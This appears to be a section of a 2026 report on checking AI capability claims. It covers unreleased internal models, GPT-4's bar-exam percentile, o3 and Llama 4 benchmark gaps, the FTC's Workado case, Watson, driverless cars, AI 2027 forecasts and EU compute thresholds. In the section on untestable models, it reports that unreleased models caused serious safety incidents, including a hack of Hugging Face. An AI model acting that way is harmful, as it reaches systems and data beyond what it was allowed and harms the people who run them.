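An evaluator who finds that a model can't do something should therefore report the date and budget of the test, and test again when a much better harness appears. New models can make an assessment outdated just as quickly. By March 2026, Cotra already considered her January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

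### Models that outsiders cannot test

Better elicitation shows what a given model can do, but not what a company's unreleased models can do. METR's longest published horizon, 27 hours, comes from tests that Kinniment and colleagues ran on public models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) says that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills also reports that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely, and that some want to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

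The sources give no measurements, so the size of the lead is unknown. If the time horizons of the companies' internal models have followed METR's public trend, which doubles every 3.6 months, a 3.6-month lead would mean a horizon of 54 hours instead of 27. Some evidence of what the internal models can do is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. These successes are all in mathematics and probably took considerable expert effort, so they show what the models can achieve but not how reliably they can do it.

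Access to a company doesn't fully solve the problem. After its eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose that the company had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, but not to publish the redacted evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors.

If companies do stop releasing their strongest models, public scores will still be a fair guide to what customers can buy, but a worse guide to what exists. Models that outsiders can't test can still affect them. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

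## Past launches and products whose claims were later checked

Outsiders can test a developer's claims about a model only after its release. Researchers, journalists and regulators have done this for a handful of famous AI claims. Some older promises, about cancer treatment and driverless cars, were made ten or more years ago, so there has been time to see whether they came true.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

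OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. It placed this score "around the top 10% of test takers". Half of the exam's marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical writing tasks.

A percentile depends on who else is in the comparison, and OpenAI didn't say whom it had used. The exam's authors don't publish percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for a source and found that an Illinois chart for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February are repeating it after failing in July. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4's rank falls as the comparison group gets stronger:

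| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution and worked out its spread from the pass rate in New York. On those assumptions, GPT-4 beat 62% of first-timers, and 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 therefore beat (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or 45%, of those who passed. The paper's abstract gives 48%, but its table agrees with this calculation. The July figure comes directly from a chart and is already 22 points below OpenAI's.

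According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who ran the original test reject the re-estimate. But a group made up mostly of people who had already failed is hard to defend as a fair sample of test takers.

GPT-4's score held up better than its percentile, at least on the multiple-choice half. Martínez ran that half 50 times and GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, against 75.7% in the original test. The essay score is less reliable because the original graders, though lawyers, had no official rubric or training in marking this exam, and they compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers whose own marks were unknown. GPT-4 also did no better than its predecessor on three other writing-heavy exams in OpenAI's report, which is some further reason for doubt.

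GPT-4's score also depended on the prompt. It got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when simply told to answer the question, and 79.5% when also given worked examples. Those scores correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time takers on that half of the exam.

Newer models do much better. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each missed between 13 and 23 of 200 bar exam questions, for scores of at least 88.5%. Descrybe sells a competing product, so it had no incentive to overstate their scores. On the LSAT, the law school admission test, GPT-4 scored 163, and *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports accuracy above 97% for five of six leading models.

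The weakness in essays has probably disappeared as well. In 2025, professors at the University of Maryland's law school graded OpenAI's o3 on the same curve as their students and gave it marks from A+ to B, according to ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* A year later, GPT-5.5 got two A+s and nothing below a B+, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). The professors suspect a plateau and may be right, but a model that already gets A+s has little room to show improvement on a law school's grading scale.

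None of these exams shows that a model can practise law. Martínez points out that the bar exam covers general principles rather than any one state's law, and that practising lawyers don't spend most of their time answering multiple-choice questions.

### OpenAI's o3

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3 with a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Most rival models scored about 2%. The same day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, within the foundation's $10,000 spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

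Customers could not buy o3 until April 2025, and what they then got was a different model. ARC Prize tested it again:

| Version of o3 | Setting | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 preview | Low computation | 76% |
| December 2024 preview | High computation | 88% |
| April 2025 release | Low effort | 41% |
| April 2025 release | Medium effort | 53% |

The release also had a high-effort setting, which returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, or about 30. Its score on all 100 could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 93%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) warns against taking the 82% as evidence that the release came close to the preview's score, because the easier puzzles tended to come back first.

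Several differences between the preview and the release could explain the drop, and their effects can't be separated. The preview used more computation per answer than any setting customers could choose. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, which the rules allow, but had not trained the release directly on them. It had also tuned the release for chat and added the ability to read images. An OpenAI employee described the release as "more optimized for real-world use cases" and for speed, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. Customers may well have preferred the release despite its lower score.

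Epoch AI, which created the FrontierMath benchmark, measured the released o3 at about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI announced in December. Both the model and the test had changed since then. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI may have used an older set of 180 problems, while its own set had 290. Dataconomy adds that OpenAI's research chief had attributed the 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings", and that the company's published results included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. A close reader of the December announcement could have found the lower figure, but most of the coverage was about the 25%.

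OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath, which the public learned only when OpenAI announced o3. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that the group needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. This is a good reason to want an independent test, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI cheated. The differences in model, computation and problems could account for the gap by themselves.

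Models now on sale appear to have beaten the December score on FrontierMath, though the sample is small. In the AISI-led experiment on token budgets, six recent models averaged 56% on their first answers to 12 FrontierMath problems. ARC Prize has replaced its puzzles twice. The released o3 scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, and *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 24% in the 2025 public competition. ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra has already nearly solved it using OpenAI's own harness.

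### Llama 4

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised two numbers that users could not reproduce. According to the announcement, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, the smaller model, Scout, had an "industry leading 10M+ token context window". The larger model, Maverick, had a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models.

LMArena converts the votes into chess-style ratings. A model rated d points above another is expected to win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes between them, or about 64% for a 100-point lead. The ratings measure visitors' preferences, so a well-formatted, confident answer can win votes without being more accurate.

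Meta did say in its announcement that the rating belonged to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, but it didn't make clear that this version was, in LMArena's words, "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena said that Meta should have been clearer, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the contests, changed its rules and added the version that people could download. That version ranked 32nd, behind several older models, according to Tech Edt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

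Presentation explains some of the difference in rank. When LMArena adjusts for length and formatting, the experimental version drops from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, but that is still far above the released version's 32nd. Either the two versions differed in more than style, or the adjustment misses much of what makes an answer appealing.

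Llama 4 Scout's ten-million-token window is a poor guide to how much context the model can use effectively. The Decoder reports that the Llama 4 models struggled with long inputs in early tests. There is no sign that the gap between advertised and effective context length has closed. Even GPT-6 Astra's good retrieval results stop at a million tokens, a tenth of Scout's window.

### Workado's AI detector

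Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and from September 2023 it charged $49 a month for unlimited use. *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, a complaint from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, describes where the 98.3% figure came from.

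Students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and posted it online with their test results. Workado took the model and the 98.3% figure, which was the result for academic text. Its customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy, but Workado never tested the tool on that. The students had tested the model on a mix of human and AI text from outside academia. Their best accuracy on that mix was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written text.

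The commission's press release then conflated these two figures. It gave accuracy on general-purpose content as "just 53 percent" and quoted an official saying that the product "did no better than a coin toss". The 53% is the share of AI text that the tool caught. If both figures come from one test with equal amounts of human and AI text, the tool must have correctly identified about 96% of the human text (the average of 96% and 53% is 74.5%), whereas a coin toss would wrongly flag half of it. The tool was close to useless for a marketer who wants to know whether AI copy will be spotted, but a student worried about a false accusation would care more about the 96%.

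Workado settled in 2025 without admitting or denying the allegations. The order bars it from advertising how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) adds that the company must describe that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, and that the order lasts 20 years. The order does not require a better detector, so the gap between advertised and actual performance could close because Workado stops quoting the number.

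### IBM Watson in cancer care

IBM's Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM then developed and sold Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for cancer patients. Winning the quiz was an achievement, but each clue was a sentence or two long and had a known answer. A cancer patient's record is long, often incomplete and sometimes contradictory, and specialists may disagree about the best treatment.

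Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, trained IBM's Watson for Oncology, partly on invented patients. Its advice therefore reflected the preferences of specialists at one hospital. Studies elsewhere mostly measured how often Watson agreed with local doctors, which can't show whether patients did better.

MD Anderson, a large cancer hospital in Texas, abandoned a separate Watson project before using it in routine care. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations. IBM later stopped selling the product, which never performed as advertised, and sold off much of its health business. Today's language models work differently and have far more medical knowledge, but they too can do well in a demonstration and fail in practice. In the Oxford trial, patients got very little benefit from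 models that did well on their own.

### Driverless cars

Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. When each man spoke, test cars could already drive long distances by themselves, but usually in good weather, on familiar roads and with a safety driver ready to take over.

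The safety driver was the important condition. A car that handles 99% of trips without help still needs a driver on all of them, because nobody knows beforehand which trips will need help. Nearly all of the commercial value comes with the last small improvement in reliability, so a decade of steady progress could look like failure to outsiders.

Both forecasts missed their dates. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, began offering the public rides without a safety driver in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, and it now carries paying passengers this way in several American cities. The cars keep to defined service areas and can receive guidance from remote staff. In 2012 many people hoped to own a car that would drive itself anywhere. Waymo's service is more limited, but for a trip across San Francisco it provides what Brin described.

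### False, unusual or early

The claims in these cases had three kinds of problems. Some were false even under the conditions they described. Some were true, but only under conditions that most users don't have. Others described something that did arrive, but years after the promised date.

| Claim | Kind | Whether the gap has closed |
|---|---|---|
| Workado's 98% accuracy | False or unsupported, according to the FTC | No sign of it |
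| Watson's value in cancer care | Unsupported, after a real success at a quiz | No |
| GPT-4 in the top 10% | True of February takers | Never for GPT-4, probably for newer models |
| o3's scores | True of a preview with more computation | By 2026 on FrontierMath, on a small sample |
| Maverick's LMArena rating | True of a version Meta did not release | No sign of it |
| Scout's ten million tokens | True as a limit on input | No sign of it |
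| Driverless cars within a few years | Early | In some cities, years late |

The boundaries between these kinds of claim aren't sharp, because disclosure can move a claim from one kind to another without any change in the product. Workado's number was true of research abstracts, but the claim was false because the company applied it to blog posts and to AI systems that the students had not tested. If the advertisement had said "98.3% on academic abstracts by ChatGPT", it would belong with o3's scores.

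Some unusual test conditions become ordinary as computation gets cheaper, and sceptics are most likely to go wrong by overlooking this. Customers could not at first get the performance behind o3's FrontierMath score, but models on sale have since exceeded that score. Time does not correct a claim based on a badly chosen comparison group, however. GPT-4 did not outscore 90% of July test takers, although its successors probably would.

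Recognising an early claim before it comes true is much harder. In 2019, Watson and driverless cars had both given impressive demonstrations, and both looked overpromised. One difference was that driverless cars had a measurable record of improvement on the real task, in miles driven and in how often a human had to intervene. Watson's rate of agreement with doctors at one hospital did not measure improvement on the real task. This comparison rests on two cases and is made in hindsight, so it is weak evidence.

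### Why no average discount follows

Epoch AI's result for o3 was about 60% below the announced score, and the released model's best full result on ARC-AGI-1 was about 40% below the preview's. Based on the average of these gaps, perhaps a careful reader should take half off any launch number.

A list like this one can overstate how far products fall short of their claims, because disappointments are more newsworthy than accurate claims. Suppose companies make 100 announcements. In 80 of them users get everything the headline number promises, and in the other 20 they get half, so the average announcement delivers 90% of what it promises. If journalists and academics write up 15 of the 20 disappointments but only 4 of the 80 accurate announcements, the 19 published cases deliver 61% on average. A reader of those cases would discount headline numbers by about 40%, when the right discount is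 10%. This happens even if every case is reported accurately, and collecting more cases in the same way wouldn't help.

The real proportions are unknown, so the true discount could be larger or smaller than in this example. The list also omits private products that quietly fail, which would have the opposite effect.

Selection also happens within a single launch. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 34 exam results, including one below the 5th percentile in competitive programming and one between the 8th and 22nd in English literature. The bar exam result became famous because it was surprising, and surprising results are more likely than others to contain errors.

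The same report includes little-remembered claims that held up. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI recorded predictions of how well it would write short programs, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. Most of the predictions were close, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. OpenAI chose to publish this, so it is a selected case too. Outside OpenAI, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) found that the GPT model of the time trailed human test takers by about 17% on the multiple-choice section, and predicted that GPT-4 might pass the whole exam "within the next 0-18 months". About three months later, The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, noted that the low end had proved accurate. Eighteen months is a generous range, but the forecast was still much better than most.

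To work out how much to discount advertised numbers, we would need a list drawn up before the results were known, such as every number in every launch announcement by five companies in one year, with a fixed date for checking each. A bet also fixes the claim and the checking date in advance, on a small scale. In 2010 the journalist Timothy Lee and a friend, Ryan Avent, bet on the future of autonomous vehicles. Lee writes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the bet came due in March 2026 and that he won. They had to settle it that month whether or not driverless cars were in the news.

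## How forecasters convert headline numbers into forecasts

A forecaster who thinks headline numbers overstate real performance must also decide whether the factor by which they overstate it will stay the same or grow. A constant factor delays every predicted date equally, while a growing one delays distant dates most.

### Discounts on level and on trend

A discount on level divides the headline number by a constant. If the headline number doubles every d months and real performance is always G times lower, real performance reaches any given value d × log₂(G) months after the headline number does. METR's 50% time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so a constant twofold gap delays the forecast date by about 3.6 months. A constant 33-fold gap, the ratio Naam calculated for OpenAI at 80% success, delays it by about 18 months, since 33 is just over five doublings.

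Because METR's time horizons are growing so fast, even a large error in their level moves a forecast date only modestly. The possible 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler found would move the date by 4.3 months.

A discount on trend assumes that real performance also grows more slowly, doubling every e months. If H is today's headline number and T is the target, the delay is

e × log₂(G) + (e − d) × log₂(T / H).

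The delay therefore keeps growing as the target gets more distant. The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts from METR's 27-hour horizon of November 2026 and gives the number of months until the horizon reaches each target.

| Target, in working time | Headline number, doubling every 3.6 months | Constant 33-fold gap | Twofold gap today, real work doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
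| 40 hours (a week) | 2.0 | 20.2 | 11.3 |
| 167 hours (a month) | 9.5 | 27.6 | 26.1 |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 22.4 | 40.5 | 51.9 |

The 33-fold gap delays the forecast date for week-long jobs more than the twofold gap with slower growth does. For year-long jobs, the twofold gap with slower growth causes the longer delay, by almost a year.

The evidence on which discount to use is mixed. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have risen together. Agents have also improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. Both findings favour discounting the level of the headline number rather than its trend. OpenAI's internal records point to slower growth, especially at 80% success, but they cover only two dates and may include some impossible jobs. A small discount on trend seems justified at 50% success, but nobody has good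 enough data to judge whether one is justified at 80%.

### From a saturated benchmark to a real job

A forecaster can list the differences between a benchmark and the real job and estimate how long each will take to overcome, instead of applying one discount. The best-known example is part of AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. The accompanying *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.

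AI 2027's "Timelines Forecast" includes a "benchmarks and gaps" method that starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring. Its forecasters counted the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could reach in eight hours. The best model at the time scored about 0.6, and an S-shaped curve fitted to past record scores reached 1.5 during 2026. The forecasters then estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 rate, it would take to get from a system that had saturated RE-Bench to a superhuman coder. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates.

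| Gap | What the AI must also handle | Lifland, median (80% range) | Jurkovic, median | FutureSearch, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Jobs of about a month | 18 (2 to 144) | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that interact | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 1.2 | 2 |
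| Specialisation | The exact projects AI companies pursue | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 6 | 13.5 |
| Everything else | Unknown difficulties | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

In Lifland's time-horizon calculation, the middle values are an 80% horizon of 2.7 hours when RE-Bench is saturated, a required horizon of 89 hours, and a doubling time of three months. Going from 2.7 to 89 hours takes five doublings, or 15 months. The full simulation gave 18 months.

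A simple sum would put Lifland's superhuman coder at around 2030. His model gave December 2028, mainly because it assumes that AI speeds up AI research as the gaps close. It also subtracts a little time because companies' internal AI models are ahead of public ones.

Lifland and Jurkovic say they had better data for time horizon and for cost and speed than for the other gaps, which they estimated "much less rigorously". Those other gaps account for 31 of the 32 months between Lifland's total and FutureSearch's. For feedback loops, FutureSearch's forecasters pointed out that agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, so an agent might lose more than a person would when nobody supplies a score.

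Critics also objected that the S-shaped curve needs a maximum score, which nobody knows. The forecasters conceded that their maximum was a guess, but changing it by 0.25 moves the saturation date by only about half a year. They also accepted that their saturation dates didn't fit well with their own time-horizon trend, and that it might be better to leave RE-Bench out.

A more general complaint is that people are bad at listing in advance what a job requires, so they discover new gaps after AI has crossed the old ones. The "everything else" row is meant to allow for this, but 5.5 months is little more than a guess, and FutureSearch's guess is almost three times as long. The gaps can also overlap. An agent that can do month-long projects has presumably learned to cope with some vague goals, and Lifland and Jurkovic shortened several estimates for this reason. Their method is still better than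 a single discount, because a critic can dispute a specific gap.

### How the forecast moved

In May 2025, a month after publication, Lifland moved the benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research. In December 2025, the forecasters disclosed a coding error in how the model calculated intermediate research speed-ups. In their example, the code produced a 3.06-fold speed-up halfway to a superhuman coder instead of the correct 1.87-fold. The error had shifted the median by about nine months.

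By then they had built a new model with a different milestone, the Automated Coder. It is defined as an AI that a company would value so much for coding that it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were growing faster than the forecasters had assumed.

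| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, benchmarks and gaps | Lifland: December 2028 |
| May 2025 | The same | Lifland: March 2030 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Halstead: January 2029; Lifland: January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone | All: likely during 2027 |

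Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also scored their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Forecasters can use this figure as a discount on trend based on a track record. The scenario places the takeover of AI research 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would come 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of through 2027. But the result depends on which predictions are graded. Naam compares the same scenario with OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success and finds the scenario 111 times too high.

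By August, the group had moved away from relying only on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagree about whether successive doublings will get quicker, and the model is very sensitive to the answer. In the 2025 version, one option made each doubling take 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then take only ten times as long as the first, so if the first takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

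Their preferred replacement is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central values were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Uplift is closer to the outcome than a benchmark score is, but much harder to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4, and starting from that value instead of 2 would bring the date forward to September 2027. METR's programmer trial gave a range of 1.04 to 1.2, and starting from 1.2 would push the date back to about May 2029.

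The November update, which followed METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic, was the largest change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret that estimate as a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Three months earlier, this had less than a 4% chance under even the group's most aggressive model. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company with this technology would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

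Five simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its main model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date was February 2027. The median was later when the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up in May. Several of the methods use figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR's estimate had the largest single influence, and outsiders can't examine most of the evidence behind it. The group had expected a smaller speed-up, and so had the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who expected only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

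### A forecast that was too cautious

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, then had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she added a little because growth might have sped up.

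Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Going from 5 to 24 hours takes 2.3 doublings, and 1.3 of them had already happened. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate alone was weak evidence, but the model had also solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest tasks at least once. In March, Cotra called her January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. In January she had given too much weight to the slower long-run trend when the recent data pointed to a faster one.

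METR's latest measurement, 27 hours in November, is close to Cotra's January median and far below her March guess, but METR has changed its tasks since she made those forecasts. It warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the old suite, and Newsroom America reports that the new one includes far longer and more open-ended tasks. If horizons on the new suite have doubled every 3.6 months since February, the best model in February would have scored about 5 hours on it, not 12. On that assumption, Cotra's March guess corresponds to at least 40 hours on the new suite, which is above the current figure but not absurdly so. Nobody can settle either forecast properly, because the old suite she was using can't reliably measure horizons this long.

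Cotra also doubts that the concept of a time horizon works for very long tasks. One person usually has to do a one-hour debugging job alone, but a team can divide a year-long software project into pieces. If most long projects divide cleanly, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Forecasters who assume that AI can't do year-long projects until horizons reach a year would then predict a date that is far too late. She thinks dividing projects this way probably won't fully work, since someone still has to understand the whole project well enough to divide it.

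### Whether capability has a scale

Lewis (2026) raises the deeper objection in *General capability* that statements about how fast AI is improving have no clear meaning. Equal steps on a maths test needn't be equal amounts of mathematical ability, whereas equal steps on a thermometer are roughly equal amounts of heat. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4, but it would be silly to call them 50% better. Lewis argues that benchmarks can rank models without showing how far apart they are.

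The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same problem. It converts scores into capability by assuming an S-shaped curve of the same form for every benchmark. Other curves can fit the data as well but would give different distances between models. The 1.7-fold speed-up in the November forecast rests largely on a version of this index, so it depends on an index point meaning the same thing in 2024 as in 2026.

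Lewis argues that time horizons aren't proportional to capability, although they look safer because human time has a true zero and two hours are twice as long as one. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability rose in proportion to minutes, the 426 minutes between these two versions would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so exponential growth in horizons may reflect steady improvement.

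This is a good argument against saying that a model with twice the horizon is twice as capable. It is a much weaker argument against a forecast of when agents will complete half of all month-long jobs, because that forecast depends on a regular relationship between horizons and dates, not on a scale of capability. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticise METR's scale on other grounds, don't dispute the exponential growth. The argument also leaves the discount on level intact, since that discount compares one length of human time with another. Using slower people to time the tasks would also have little effect on the trend, provided that they are slower by the same factor on every task.

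However, the size of a discount does depend on how much harder tasks get with each doubling in length. Part of Naam's 33-fold gap, from about 12 minutes to 30, falls in a range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI. The rest of the gap is 3.7 doublings. If OpenAI's jobs behave like METR's tasks, only those doublings should count, and the delay is closer to 13 months than 18.

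Lewis also questions whether progress really sped up in 2024. METR's short tasks need one action and its longer ones need many in a row. When an agent's reliability per action rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a 20-action task triples, from 12% to 36%. Steady improvement in reliability would therefore look like acceleration once models reached the longer tasks. The Epoch index also starts rising faster at about that time, but Lewis thinks the many new reasoning benchmarks introduced then could have produced a similar illusion. The faster trend is still the better guide for forecasting long tasks, because researchers measured it on long tasks. Lewis's argument matters more to forecasters who expect progress to speed up again because it appeared to do so in 2024.

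### A forecasting procedure

Forecasters should start by stating the outcome precisely enough that two people would later agree on whether it had happened. "AI can do research" is too vague, so a forecaster might instead write "Agents at OpenAI complete, without help, half of the 40-hour research jobs that staff give them."

The next step is to use the evidence closest to that outcome, even if it is thinner than the benchmark data. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. For the OpenAI question, the company's records imply a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours in October 2026, doubling about every five months. At that rate, reaching 40 hours would take 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, until mid-2028.

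A second estimate can start from METR's 27 hours and adjust for newcomers taking 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. Dividing by 9.5, the geometric mean of that range, gives 2.8 hours, close to the figure from OpenAI's records. At METR's faster doubling time, the forecast date is January 2028. The two estimates differ almost entirely because they assume different trends.

Forecasters should count each difference only once. Naam's 33-fold ratio probably already includes the difference between insiders and outsiders, so a forecaster who divided by 33 and again by 9.5 would add about a year unnecessarily.

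Forecasters should then give a wider range of dates than feels natural. In this example, doubling times from 3.6 to 7 months, with a possible 2.3-fold error in the starting level, give dates from September 2027 to the end of 2029. That range doesn't account for a pause in development, a shortage of chips, or a change in which jobs people delegate. Past forecasts have been both too high and too low. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast for the best SWE-bench Verified score in 2025 was 88%, and the result was 81%. On the Cybench hacking tasks, forecasts were too low, and by a larger margin.

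Finally, forecasters should record each forecast with its date, the success rate, the version of the test, and what happens if somebody replaces the test. Cotra's forecast included all but the last. Forecasters should also record the discount separately, because a forecast can be right by luck when the benchmark trend and the discount are both wrong. If the right discount applies to the horizon's level and not its growth rate, METR's horizon should still be about 12 times OpenAI's internal one a year from now. If METR's horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months and OpenAI's every five months, the ratio should be about 23 by then.

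## Compute thresholds in law and the gap between nominal and effective computation

Lawmakers have to choose a threshold that will apply to models nobody has built yet, whereas forecasters can revise an estimate whenever new data arrive. The EU and three American states have set thresholds for the amount of computation used in training.

### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. The Act classes such a model as one "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack. *The EU can now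 inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10^25.

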